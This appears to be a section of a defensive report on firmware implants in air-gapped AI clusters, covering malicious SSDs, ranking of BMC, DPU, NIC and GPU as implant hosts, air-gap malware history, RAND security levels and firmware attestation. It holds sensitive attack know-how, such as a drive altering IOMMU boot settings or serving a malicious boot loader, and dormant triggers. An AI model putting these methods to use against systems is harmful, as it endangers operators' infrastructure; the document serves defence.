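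| Altered boot settings | Linux restarted with the IOMMU off | Bypassed | Doesn't normally check the file | Prevents it if the boot files are also out of the drive's reach |
| Search of stored files | An image-recognition model on the drive processed 1,000 pictures in under 10 minutes | No effect | No effect | Prevents it |

The trigger would also work in an isolated cluster, because the key only has to reach the drive in data that the server stores. It could arrive in a software package or a training dataset as easily as in a cookie.

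The drive returned a malicious copy of the start-up program the first time the server read the file and the genuine copy afterwards. This gave the attackers root access before any other program ran, and later scans found nothing wrong with the file.

The IOMMU blocked the direct attack on memory, but the researchers found a way around it. Linux reads its IOMMU setting from a boot file, which was stored on the malicious drive. The drive changed the setting, and after the next restart it could reach all of the server's memory. This works only if the drive can read and change the boot files, so a server that keeps them on a different, trusted device should be safe from it. The IOMMU's other limits, such as its coarse blocks, apply to drives as well as network cards.

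The researchers also tested a device that identified itself as an NVMe drive but never became ready for use. Linux and Windows reported a fault but left the device enabled, and it could still attempt DMA. A drive that appears to have failed should therefore be removed at the next opportunity, even if the server runs normally without it.

The device in these tests was a small computer imitating a drive. The researchers did not reprogram a commercial SSD or get past its signature check. A real controller has less memory and no general-purpose operating system, so an attacker would find it harder to run an image-recognition model there, though reading the server's memory and altering a boot file are much simpler tasks. The tests are strong evidence of what a malicious drive could do, but they don't show how hard it would be to turn a current enterprise drive into one.

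### Enterprise NVMe drives

Data-center drives should be harder to infect than the consumer models in these studies, because makers normally sign the firmware and the controller checks the signature. Protections beyond signing vary. In a conference abstract published by the storage industry association SNIA, an SSD supplier described protection and recovery of drive firmware as an emerging area in which each vendor has its own implementation.

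NVMe lets a drive keep firmware images in up to seven slots and run one of them. An update normally writes only one slot, and an administrator on the host can usually make the drive start from a different one. The operator should therefore write the current release to every writable slot. Some drives have a read-only slot with the factory release, which may contain flaws that the maker has since fixed.

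Rollback protection also differs by model. Some data-center drives store a minimum security version and refuse firmware below it. The maker raises the minimum only for certain fixes, so the drive may still accept an older release whose flaws are less serious.

The SNIA abstract proposes sending replacement firmware over the server's management connection to a data-center drive whose firmware is damaged. An operator could then repair the drive without relying on the host, but the BMC would deliver the image, leaving the drive's own signature check as the only protection against a compromised BMC.

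The failures of the older SSDs suggest what to ask a supplier before buying several thousand drives:

- Does the controller's permanent code check every later stage of start-up, including anything in a separate SPI flash chip?
- Has the maker turned off the debug port on production drives?
- Do diagnostic commands require a signature?
- Does the drive contain any secret that could sign firmware for other drives?
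- Which older releases will the drive refuse, and what is in each firmware slot?
- Can the drive report a measurement of its firmware from separate hardware such as Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design?

Server makers often ship their own versions of a drive's firmware with different version numbers, so a drive maker's notice about a flaw may not mention the server maker's version. The owner of a B300 should ask NVIDIA whether a particular flaw affects the drive firmware listed in its update guide.

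Drives are cheap compared with GPUs and easier to replace than most other parts that could host an implant. For a server of unknown history, it therefore makes more sense to fit new drives from a separate supplier than to clean the old ones. A new drive could have its own implant from the factory, but whoever previously had access to the server would have no control over it.

### What secure erase can do

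Secure erase removes ordinary data from an SSD better than overwriting does, but the drive's firmware carries out the command. An implant can report success and erase nothing, or erase everything except its own hidden area. The host has no standard way to check the flash directly, and Ahn and Lee call for a new command to verify deletion.

On drives that encrypt everything they store, secure erase may only delete the data key, which fails if a copy of the key survives. Meijer and van Gastel found that the Samsung 840 EVO moved its stored keys around the flash to spread wear. About one time in 20, an older copy remained after an update until the drive overwrote it roughly a week later. On the SanDisk X600, older copies could last much longer. The researchers recovered keys from before a password change, not after a secure erase, but a poorly designed erase could fail in the same way.

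An operator who has to keep an old drive should rewrite its firmware before erasing the data, because a clean release is more likely to erase the data properly. This is weak protection against an implant built to survive updates, since the old firmware usually installs the new one. Physical destruction is safer for storage that has held weights. SNIA describes it as one of the three levels of disposal in the IEEE 2883 standard, along with clearing and purging.

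### Encrypting data before it reaches the drive

With host-side encryption, the server's main processors encrypt each block before sending it to the drive. Linux does this with dm-crypt. The drive stores only encrypted data, so an implant can't search the files, recognize a trigger or replace a chosen program with a working malicious one. A copy of the weights hidden in the reserve would be useless without the key. This is a much stronger defense than the drive's built-in encryption, where the suspect controller holds the key and handles the unencrypted data.

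Encryption protects against a malicious drive only if the drive can't get the key. If the IOMMU is off or loosely configured, an NVMe drive can read the key from the server's memory. The key also can't be on the same drive in readable form. The server has to load its boot files before it can decrypt anything, so those files need to come from a separate trusted device or pass a signature check that covers the settings as well as the code. On a server with two mirrored boot drives, each drive holds a full copy of the boot files and could alter it.

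Encryption alone doesn't prevent tampering, because XTS, the usual method for disks, has no authentication. According to Meijer and van Gastel, changing the stored data makes the affected 16-byte piece decrypt to random data. An implant can therefore damage files but can't choose their new contents. It can also return an older encrypted version of the same block, which decrypts correctly, so it could undo a security update one block at a time.

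Linux can also protect the operating system with dm-verity, which checks every block of a read-only system image against a set of hashes. If a signed boot file contains the root hash, a drive can't return an old or altered block without causing a read error. This would have stopped the altered start-up program in the tests by Wertenbroek and Dassatti. It doesn't work for data that changes, such as training checkpoints, so those need their own hashes, stored on another machine.

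The main objection to software encryption is speed. Wertenbroek and Dassatti cite reports that it cuts storage performance to between 50% and 80% of the original. A training job that keeps most of its data in memory may slow down less, and an operator can measure the effect on one server. If encrypting the whole dataset slows the job too much, the operating system, weights and checkpoints should come first, because an attacker gains most from altering or stealing them.

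## Ranking the possible hosts in a cluster with no outside connection

The BMC is the most suspect component in an isolated cluster, whether the attacker came in through the supply chain or through the host. The ranking of the other six components likely to hold an implant depends on the route.

### Seven hosts compared

The table compares the hosts on five criteria. The difficulty of writing a component's firmware limits who can plant an implant there, and what erases the implant determines how long it stays. An implant's reach can include the server's memory, network traffic and other servers. An implant that runs on standby power can act while the server appears to be off. Visibility is how likely the operator is to find the implant.

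No component in an isolated cluster has a route to the internet, which is often the most valuable thing an implant can have on an ordinary network. Paths to other servers and to the GPUs therefore matter more, as does the ability to last for months without help from the attacker.

| Host | How hard to write | What removes an implant | What it can reach | Runs on standby power | How visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
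| BMC | Often easy with root on the host and an open command channel | A rewrite that doesn't run the old firmware and that covers the settings area | Power, screen, boot media and UEFI flash, host memory on some models, other BMCs | Yes | Low, unless someone reads the flash chip |
| DPU | Moderate, since it trusts the host by default but checks signatures | A rewrite of all eight stores, starting with the card's BMC | Network traffic, host memory if the IOMMU allows it, the management network | The card's BMC does | Moderate, since the operator can log in to its Linux system, but an implant could falsify the results |
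| UEFI | Moderate, depending on the maker's write protection | A rewrite through a clean BMC | Everything on the host from start-up onward | No | Fairly good, since the operator can compare its flash with a reference image |
| SSD | Hard on current models, if the maker's checks work | Replacing the drive | Every file on it, host memory if the IOMMU allows it | No | Very low, with no standard command for reading the firmware back |
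| HMC | Fairly hard, since known flaws let a BMC administrator run code on it but don't provide a lasting change | A rewrite, after the BMC's | Updates, settings and readings for the GPU tray | Probably not | Low, since the operator sees it mainly through the BMC |
| NIC | Hard on ConnectX cards | A supervised rewrite or a new card | Training traffic, host memory, often GPU memory | Usually for on-board Ethernet, probably not for ConnectX-8 | Very low, since few outsiders can read its firmware |
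| GPU | Very hard | A supervised rewrite, if NVIDIA's release is clean | Weights in use, other GPUs over NVLink | No | Very low, since some of the firmware is encrypted |

### How the order depends on the attacker

An attacker who briefly gets root on a server, perhaps through a tampered software package, can change only the firmware that the server itself can write. An attacker in the supply chain may be able to add code before the maker signs it, or install a substitute part. How hard a component is to write to then matters much less, and the components that an operator can't inspect rank higher.

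| Position | Attacker who briefly controls the host | Attacker in the supply chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BMC | BMC |
| 2 | DPU | NIC |
| 3 | UEFI | SSD |
| 4 | SSD | DPU |
| 5 | HMC | GPU |
| 6 | NIC | UEFI |
| 7 | GPU | HMC |

The BMC ranks first in both columns because it is the only host that runs on standby power, controls the server and shares a network with every other server. It is also the only one of the seven that attackers are known to have used to erase servers repeatedly.

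For the attacker on the host, UEFI could reasonably rank above the DPU, because researchers have found UEFI implants in real attacks, while the only known DPU bootkit comes from a conference talk. The DPU ranks higher here because it has its own network connection and eight places to hide code, and because the host can write to it until the operator locks the host out. UEFI is also easier to clean. In a server without DPUs, the components ranked below the DPU move up.

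The NIC moves up the most in the second column because the ConnectX cards carry the training traffic and operators have almost no way to examine them. UEFI moves down because its flash is the easiest to compare with a reference image, though the comparison won't reveal an implant if the attacker altered the manufacturer's own release. The HMC ranks last because an attacker who could tamper with any part would gain little from it that the BMC or the GPU doesn't offer.

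If an attacker intercepts a shipment but has no signing key, the GPU and the ConnectX cards drop back to the bottom of the ranking because they still check signatures. The SSD moves up to second place because the attacker can replace a drive with an imitation like the one Wertenbroek and Dassatti built.

Most operators can't tell which kind of attacker they face, but a server's history gives some guidance. The first column fits second-hand machines and those that spent time on another network, and the second fits new machines that passed through several resellers.

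### What an implant can do without a connection

**An implant can stay dormant until triggered.** The trigger could be a date, a number of restarts or a key hidden in a dataset that the server stores. TechRadar's *New Windows malware lays dormant until a custom command activates it* describes SLEEPWALKER, a Windows backdoor that can sit idle for weeks until it receives specially made network signals. In an isolated cluster, such a signal would have to come from another machine inside or arrive in something the operator brings in.

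Waiting has drawbacks for the attacker, who has to decide in advance what the implant will do and can't correct a mistake. A firmware update might remove the implant without the attacker knowing.

**A BMC implant can spread over the management network.** A thousand B300 servers have 3,000 BMCs with network access, counting those on the DPUs. If the BMCs can reach each other and run the same vulnerable release, one compromised server may be enough to infect the rest. Nobody appears to have documented a worm spreading between BMCs in real use, but the login flaws it would need are public.

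**It can damage or disable hardware.** The implant found in Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers erased disks, and Eclypsium has warned that a BMC could also harm components by raising their voltage. The best-known case of sabotage at an isolated site is Stuxnet, a worm that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium plant. It got in on a USB device, according to Dark Reading's *USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems*. Isolation helps least against sabotage, because the attacker doesn't need to get any data back. If implants in a thousand servers all acted on the same date, the operator would have no clean machines to fall back on.

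**The implant can store data until hardware leaves the site.** This is less useful the more data the attacker wants. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes. An SSD with 4 TB of flash has between 280 GB and 1.1 TB in reserve, so a 2 TB model would fill the reserves of two to eight drives, and the attacker would have to recover all of them. A DPU's 128 GB drive holds even less.

A secret as small as a 256-bit encryption key, which takes up 32 bytes, would fit in the flash of almost any component in the server, including a network card returned under warranty. The key is valuable if the attacker can also get an encrypted copy of the weights, for example from a discarded drive. Knowledge of training methods is compact too. RAND noted in its July 2026 report that some algorithmic insights can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A technician's laptop that connects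 to the management network could carry either kind of secret out of the cluster.

**An implant may be able to send data out without a network.** Researchers have shown many ways to do this from an isolated computer. Ahmed (2026) reports in *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* that the latest, published in October 2026, leaks data through USB power controls and changes in how a phone charges. Others turn a SATA cable or a memory bus into a radio transmitter. All of them require a receiver nearby. In a data center that usually means an accomplice or a second compromised device, and an accomplice with that access could probably remove a drive instead.

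### Malware that has crossed air gaps

The most useful record of real attacks is a review by ESET (2021) of 17 sets of malware built over about 15 years to attack isolated networks. All 17 were for spying, and at least one also carried out sabotage. They all attacked Windows and used USB drives to carry data across the air gap. ESET found no actual or suspected case of malware using a covert physical signal.

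ESET divides these tools into two types. With most of them, which it calls "connected", the attacker infected a computer with internet access, and the malware then infected any USB drive plugged into it. When the drive reached the isolated network, the malware ran there, collected files and saved them on the drive for the return trip. The rarer "offline" tools involved no internet-connected computer, so somebody on site had to carry the drive.

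About half of the tools could only send data out. The attackers couldn't send them new commands, so the malware carried out fixed tasks, usually surveying the system and stealing files. The attackers evidently considered these limited tools worth the effort. An implant in an isolated cluster would face the same restriction.

Several of the individual cases show how the first infection happens:

- Agent.btz infected a laptop attached to the network of US Central Command, then spread to classified networks. The Pentagon spent nearly a year removing it, according to slides from Ben-Gurion University of the Negev.
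- The group behind USBferry moved from a military hospital to the military's isolated network. Trend Micro concluded that the attackers look for less secure organizations connected to the real target. For an AI cluster, that could be a maintenance contractor.

Attacks have continued since 2021. Help Net Security's *GoldenJackal APT group breaches air-gapped systems in Europe* reports that a group called GoldenJackal attacked isolated systems at a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019. The group later attacked a government organization in the European Union. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes how the group used some infected machines to collect files, some to pass files and commands to other machines, and some to send data out.

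The newest well-documented case is a North Korean campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes two tools that work together. One hides the files on a USB drive and replaces them with shortcuts of the same names, which infect the next computer when someone clicks on them. The other keeps commands and stolen data in a hidden folder on the drive, runs the commands meant for the computer it is on, and saves the output for the return trip.

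This record doesn't transfer directly to AI servers, which run Linux, where a Windows shortcut does nothing. But the computer staff use to download updates and copy them to a drive may well run Windows, and malware there could replace a firmware package before it reaches the cluster. The signature check on the device would then be the main protection.

The record is also incomplete, because ESET relies on reports from computers that run its products, and isolated machines don't send any. Several of the tools were active for years before anyone exposed them, and four of the 17 became known only in the first half of 2020.

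Isolated networks also sometimes contact the internet by accident. Many classified US networks run automatic tests for such contact. One expert told RAND, for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), that these networks had about 300 unintended communications a year. An implant that regularly tried to call out might eventually get through during one of them.

### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* is the usual starting point for discussing how well an AI developer should protect itself against states. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. The table lists the levels, with examples of measures relevant to firmware.

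| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of defense | Measures relevant to firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified | Devices with a root of trust |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Not specified | Reviews of suppliers' security |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 2 | Frequent comparison with a known-good configuration |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states | 4 | Source-code audits and validation of hardware |
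| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 | Hardware made internally or by an extremely reliable source, and a fully isolated network for stored weights |

Isolating a cluster therefore meets one requirement for SL5 but does not bring the cluster close to that level. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. In a later essay for IFP, a US think tank, some of the same researchers proposed a national program to reach SL5.

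A draft standard for the top level followed in March 2026. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They want AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and concentrate on measures that take years to prepare. These include:

- an isolated network, with a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights
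- encrypted physical media for any transfer above that limit
- shielded racks that cut radio emissions to a ten-billionth of their power, over a range that includes the frequencies of the SATA and memory-bus transmitters
- tests on a sample of AI accelerators before acceptance, to confirm that they keep the host out of their memory and reject unsigned firmware.

Two of these measures leave openings for a firmware implant. All the tools in ESET's review crossed the air gap on physical media, so the encrypted drives need as much protection as the network they replace. Testing a sample of accelerators can reveal that a security feature doesn't work, but an implant with a valid signature would pass the test. However, the draft also calls for inspecting critical hardware with X-rays and other methods.

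### How likely is an implant?

People who consider firmware implants a serious danger start with what states can do. RAND cites press reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of implants, both physical and digital. A state can reuse a tool once it has developed it, so each additional target costs much less than the first. By 2010, the NSA was intercepting shipments of servers.

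The targets have also become more valuable. Thiergart and colleagues consider an AI lab close to automating its own research, which rival states would have strong reasons to steal from or sabotage. The lab's cluster would take a long time to plan and build, and it would contain thousands of identical servers from a few suppliers, so an attacker would have time to study the firmware and several chances to reach the hardware.

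Supporters of this view think the small number of known cases understates the danger, especially in firmware, which few owners ever examine. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

After more than a decade of searching, researchers have confirmed only a handful of firmware implants in real attacks, and nobody has publicly confirmed one in an AI server. Kaspersky found the Equation group's drive module on very few victims, which suggests that even a group with a working firmware implant rarely needed it.

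Attackers can also use easier methods than firmware implants. Every tool in ESET's review got into the isolated network on a USB drive. *Mind The Gap* (2024) adds insiders and contaminated software as ways in. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a major risk but differed widely on supply chain attacks. An employee with access to the weights can copy them without knowing anything about BMC firmware. An implant also exposes an expensive tool to anyone who reads the flash chip, and without a return channel, the attacker may never learn whether it worked. ESET argues that defenders should first block the methods attackers have already used, then turn to theoretical ones.

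The skeptics are probably right about most clusters. An operator who runs published models on rented hardware has little worth a state's effort, and should spend first on controlling removable media, software and staff access. Those controls also make it harder to install an implant from the host.

Their argument is weaker for the few clusters that hold the most valuable unreleased models. Kaspersky concluded that the Equation group reserved its drive module for its most valuable targets, and such a cluster would be that kind of target. Isolation also removes the easy remote routes, which makes people, removable media and the supply chain relatively more attractive to an attacker. The operator of such a cluster should assume that a capable state will try to compromise the hardware at some point, even though there is no good basis for estimating its chance of success.

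Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures could stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. An operator can take the cheaper precautions without settling that dispute. Rewriting the BMC firmware, replacing second-hand drives and stopping BMCs from reaching each other cost little compared with a rack of GPUs, and they also protect against ordinary criminals.

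## Checking firmware with roots of trust and attestation

An implant can fake a version number, so attestation relies on evidence from hardware that the suspect firmware can't rewrite. On a DGX B300, attestation could cover about half the components. It is good at detecting altered code but much weaker against malicious code with a valid signature.

### Protect, detect, recover

Server makers often advertise compliance with SP 800-193, the firmware guidelines that NIST finalized in 2018. Regenscheid's draft builds them on three duties:

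- Protection keeps firmware and its critical settings intact, for example by checking that updates are authentic.
- Detection finds out when someone has corrupted either of them.
- Recovery restores them to a good state, after a detected change or when an administrator forces it.

Recovery covers only the firmware and its critical data. It doesn't bring back files that an implant erased.

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification of an open-source root of trust, pairs each of SP 800-193's three duties with its own root of trust: protecting firmware, detecting corruption and recovering from it. It notes that one chip can perform all three or several can share them, so an operator who reads "SP 800-193 compliant" on a data sheet should ask which chip performs each duty, and for which components. Binarly got an altered kernel past the root of trust on Supermicro's X13SEM-F.

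Attestation is a form of detection in which someone outside the device makes the comparison. A device that only checks itself can refuse to start when it finds a bad signature, but if it finds nothing wrong, it gives the operator no evidence to examine.

### From permanent code to a signed report

A device with its own root of trust starts by running code that the maker built permanently into the chip. The chip also holds a random secret, different in every unit, which the maker usually burns into fuses.

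DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) is a common way to combine the two. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, designed it for chips that have no access to TPM. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) sets out the steps:

1. When the chip resets, the permanent code starts. No other code can read the secret.
2. The permanent code calculates a hash of the next piece of firmware, called the first measured code.
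3. It puts the secret and the hash through a one-way function, which produces a new secret value.
4. It blocks access to the original secret, erases any trace of it from memory, and starts the measured code with the new value.

With HMAC, a standard function for mixing a key with data, the third step is:

new value = HMAC(device secret, hash(first measured code))

Nobody can work backward from the new value to the device secret.

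In Caliptra, the measured code then hashes the next stage's firmware and mixes that hash with its own value to produce the next stage's value. Each stage gets a key pair derived from its value, and the previous stage issues a certificate containing the public key and the firmware's hash. The last stage signs the report that goes to the verifier.

Suppose the first measured code is the five bytes "hello". Its SHA-256 hash begins 2cf24dba. An attacker changes a single bit, turning the code into "Hello". The hash then begins 185f8db3, and the remaining 56 digits are also unrelated to the old ones.

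Because the hash is different, the device derives a different key. The altered code can either report its true hash, which doesn't match the reference value, or put 2cf24dba in the report. The key that belongs to 2cf24dba doesn't exist on the chip while the altered code is running, so the altered code has to sign the false report with the only key it has. The permanent code wrote the certificate for that key before the altered code started, and the certificate contains 185f8db3, which doesn't match the report.

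Real firmware is far longer, and NVIDIA's devices use longer hashes, but the check works the same way. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes two certificates that contain hashes, one for the hardware configuration and first firmware stage, and one for the firmware that runs afterwards.

If the device also checks signatures, firmware with the changed byte shouldn't start. Attestation is most useful when that check has a flaw, as Supermicro's did, or when the firmware has a valid signature but isn't the version the operator expects.

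### Questioning a device over SPDM

SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), another DMTF standard, gives the server a common way to request these reports from parts made by many companies.

The requester and the device first agree on a protocol version and a set of algorithms. The requester fetches the device's certificates, then requests measurements and includes a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The device signs its measurements together with the nonce, so a recording of an earlier reply will fail verification.

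The operator should choose the nonce. On the switch trays of a GB200 rack, NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes one interface where the nonce is optional, and the BMC generates one if the operator leaves it out. A compromised BMC could then reuse an old nonce and return the old reply that goes with it.

A verifier then evaluates the reply. In a design from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data-center hardware designs, the verifier determines which devices are present, collects their measurements, checks each certificate back to a trusted root, checks the signature, and either accepts the device or decides on a remedy. The verifier can be the server itself, its BMC or a trusted outside service. In an isolated cluster, the BMC is the most suspect component, so the verifier should be a separate machine.

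In practice, the BMC usually still carries the messages. In NVIDIA's switch trays, the BMC collects the signed measurements, and the outside verifier fetches them from there over Redfish. OpenBMC's *redfish spdm attestation* proposes a similar arrangement for the many servers that run that software.

A compromised BMC can't forge the signatures it passes on, but it can drop a request, so the operator should treat a missing reply as a failure. In principle, it could also forward the request to a clean device of the same model in another server and return that device's genuine reply. To prevent this, the operator can record each device's certificate when it arrives and reject any later reply that doesn't match it.

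Gu and colleagues report that for GPUs in confidential mode, the verifier runs in the encrypted virtual machine and gathers five certificates, two from the GPU and three from NVIDIA's driver. It replaces the driver's copy of the root certificate with its own, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. The GPU then returns a report with 64 measurement records. The newer GPUs release their encryption keys only after this check succeeds, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

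### Where reference values come from

To check a firmware hash, a verifier needs a correct one to compare it with. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* states that NVIDIA vouches for the identity of its network devices and supplies their reference values. NVIDIA provides these values in a standard file format called CoRIM and encourages customers to build their own verifiers with them.

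According to NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements*, each set of values for an external root of trust covers both the root of trust and the component it protects. NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements* warns that a firmware update can change how the records are numbered. A verifier therefore needs new reference files with every update, even for records that look familiar.

### Titan, Cerberus, Caliptra and NVIDIA's two designs

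A root of trust can be a separate chip on the board or a block inside the chip that it checks.

| Design | Position | What it does | Can outsiders study it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Titan | Separate chip, in Google's own servers | Checks the flash before the machine starts and monitors later access to it | Only in part |
| Microsoft's Cerberus | Separate chip | Checks the flash, filters writes to it, and can question roots of trust on other cards | Yes, Microsoft published the design |
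| Caliptra | Inside a processor, GPU, network chip or SSD controller | Measures firmware and signs reports. Version 2 can add updates and recovery | Yes, both circuits and firmware |
| NVIDIA's external root of trust | Separate chip beside a BMC, UEFI flash, FPGA or NVLink switch | Checks firmware, and reports on both stored copies | No |
| NVIDIA's built-in root of trust | Inside GPUs, ConnectX cards and BlueField cards | Checks and measures the device's own firmware | No |

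Titan matters mainly to people who rent machines from Google, while Cerberus influenced a wider range of equipment. For example, Xilinx's *SPDM Attestation* describes accelerator cards that return measurements to a Cerberus chip or a BMC. The five request types it lists don't include one for fetching a certificate, so the verifier apparently can't confirm which card replied. A purchase contract should therefore require signed measurements and certificates, because "supports SPDM" is too vague.

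A root of trust on a separate chip can protect a component that has no protection of its own, but its wiring is exposed. CHIPS Alliance points out that an attacker with reasonable skill and physical access can put a small circuit (an interposer) on the SPI connection. The interposer could supply genuine firmware to the root of trust and altered firmware to the processor. Building the root of trust into the processor makes this much harder.

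Caliptra's design has a similar gap. It measures its own firmware directly, but in its basic mode it depends on the rest of the chip to send it the other measurements. The specification's threat table includes a chip that sends false measurements but lists no countermeasure.

Two other features of Caliptra would help the owner of an isolated cluster. Both the maker and the owner can sign the firmware, and if the chip's fuses hold a hash of the owner's key, Caliptra refuses firmware unless it has both signatures. Stealing the maker's key would then not be enough to install an implant. The owner can also add random data to the chip, which gives it a new identity that the maker never knew.

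NVIDIA's external root of trust gives an unusually full report, with hashes of the active and backup copies of the component's firmware and of the fuses that prevent rollback and revoke old keys. The backup copy's hash would expose an implant left there after an update. The report also shows how many times anyone has installed a debug token, a signed file that unlocks extra access for repair. The two firmware copies can differ for a few minutes after an update while the chip copies the new firmware to the backup, so the operator should wait before comparing them.

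### What supports attestation in 2026

| Component | Attestation | What the buyer should ask or test |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | Yes, in confidential mode | Whether the server can also collect signed reports in ordinary mode |
| AMD and other accelerators | Depends on the model | Which firmware the report covers, and who supplies reference values |
| ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 | Yes | Whether the installed release reports debug tokens and settings |
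| Other network cards | Depends on the model | Whether replies carry a signature |
| BlueField-3 | NVIDIA's documents disagree | Whether a card of the exact model returns valid measurements |
| BMC and UEFI | Yes, where a root of trust covers them | Which start-up stages and settings it covers |
| NVLink switches | Yes on GB200 switch trays | Whether an eight-GPU baseboard does the same |
| SSDs | Some models | Whether the server maker's own firmware version has reference values |
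| Power supplies, CPLDs, fans, optical modules | Usually none | Whether another chip checks their firmware |

NVIDIA's documentation is inconsistent about whether the BlueField-3 supports attestation. NVIDIA lists it among the devices that do, and *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* explains how to query its two roots of trust, a built-in one for the network and Arm firmware and an external one for the card's BMC. But *BlueField-3 Measurements* still has a note that support will come in a future release. Even when attestation works, the list of measurements has one entry for the Arm side's firmware and none for the operating system on the card's 128 GB drive, so it might not cover a bootkit like the one Lyakhov and Michael built.

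The ConnectX cards also differ by generation. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Manifest* gives hashes for four start-up stages of the ConnectX-7 but none for its settings. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* adds hashes of the firmware settings and a security version number. The early ConnectX-8 measurement format left the debug-token field unused, so a card running an old firmware release won't report whether debug access is unlocked.

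SSDs have no single standard for attestation support. The SNIA abstract lists failed attestation as one of the events that should lead to recovery of a data-center drive, so at least part of the industry expects drives to support attestation.

Just under 40 of the 81 components in a B300 are GPUs, ConnectX cards, DPUs, external roots of trust, or parts that those roots of trust probably protect. This count assumes that the B300's external roots of trust work like the ones in the switch trays and that NVIDIA's DPU documents are correct. The largest groups among the remaining components are the power supplies, "SMA" controllers, drives and CPLDs. Some of the drives may support attestation. CHIPS Alliance includes BMCs, power supplies, memory modules and CPLDs in the scope of Caliptra 2.0, but that doesn't mean anyone sells versions that use it.

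Caliptra can store at most eight measurements before its own firmware starts, and a chip that exceeds this limit must turn attestation off until the next full restart. A device may therefore stop attesting after a settings change for a harmless reason, but the operator still has to find the cause.

### Verifying inside a sealed cluster

NVIDIA's standard GPU verifier uses two online services. One supplies reference files for the installed driver and VBIOS, and the other reports whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate. Neither is available inside an isolated cluster, but the signature checks don't need a connection.

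The operator can bring in what the verifier needs:

1. On a connected computer, download the reference files for the exact releases in use. For ConnectX cards, NVIDIA's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)* notes that the files also come with the firmware releases. The files for BlueField-3 are on the online service.
2. Get NVIDIA's root certificates separately, preferably from more than one place, and check that the signatures on the files lead back to them.
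3. Save the current revocation status of the certificates and write down the date.
4. Carry everything in on controlled media and check the signatures again inside.
5. Run the verifier on a dedicated machine, with a policy that names the accepted versions.

NVIDIA has published the source code of its GPU verifier, so the operator can adapt it to read local files instead of contacting the services. This requires some engineering work, which is best finished before the cluster is sealed.

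The saved revocation list goes out of date. If NVIDIA later revokes a certificate because someone stole a key, the isolated verifier will keep accepting that certificate until the next import. An operator who owns the hardware can partly compensate with a fixed list of the devices that belong in the cluster. A B300 server should return 27 signed reports, one from each GPU, ConnectX card and external root of trust, and two from each DPU. A list for 1,000 servers would therefore hold about 27,000 identities, which is a small database. CHIPS Alliance recommends such a list for the identities that owners create, because no general service exists to revoke them.

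Some cards also let the owner install certificates alongside NVIDIA's. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates* describes spare slots for this, and BlueField-3 also has them. The cluster's own certificate authority could then certify each card if both the card and the verifier support the extra slots. On BlueField, the Redfish route accepts only the slot with NVIDIA's certificates.

Comparing the machines with each other also helps, and it needs no file from the manufacturer. Eight thousand ConnectX-8 cards with the same part number, release and settings should return the same firmware hashes, so any card that differs is worth investigating. This comparison won't find an implant that was already on every card in the batch.

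### What a correct report can miss

Attestation shows which firmware a device loaded, but a device running an old release with a known flaw can still pass, because that release usually has its own reference file. NVIDIA's GPU verifier, for example, reads the VBIOS version from the GPU's report and fetches the file for that version, so a rolled-back GPU can match its reference values. A rule that accepts only named current versions would catch this. The verifier should also check the security version number, which the maker raises when a fix must not be undone. ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 cards report the lowest security version they will accept, but NVIDIA's reference files omit that number, so the operator has to compare it separately.

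A second problem is that the device calculates most hashes when it loads the firmware, so they don't reflect an attack that later exploits a flaw and changes only the copy in memory. The ConnectX flaws that let a virtual machine run code on the card could be used this way, and the card's next report might still show the expected hashes. The operator should therefore restart the device before requesting a report, or unplug the server if the device runs on standby power.

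An attacker who has copied a key may still be able to use it after a restart. With DICE, the same firmware on the same chip produces the same secret value at every start. Trusted Computing Group warns that a device that leaks this value may be open to impersonation. Whoever has it can sign reports for firmware that is no longer running. An update that changes the first measured code also changes the value, so after a serious flaw the operator should install the fix, record the new identity and stop accepting the old one. If the fix changes only later firmware, the value stays the same, and an attacker who copied it may still be able to impersonate the device.

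Settings are the third gap, as Moore's altered Supermicro settings file showed. NVIDIA's network cards measure their firmware settings, but some of those measurements have no reference value. The ConnectX-8 has one for its general hardware configuration, while NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Measurements* lists none for the same item on the newer card. BlueField-3 reports hashes of its rollback counters and security settings without reference values for them. In the GB200 switch trays, the TPM measures the boot loaders but only part of the UEFI settings. The operator has to collect the TPM's reports over a different network from the BMC's.

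Operators can still use a measurement that has no reference value. The device signs the hash, so the operator can record it when the server arrives and investigate any later change. NVIDIA advises verifiers to ignore records that have no reference value, which makes sense for a serial number or a build date, but a hash of security settings is worth recording. Comparing hashes can't show whether the settings were safe when the server arrived, and it doesn't help with settings that no chip measures.

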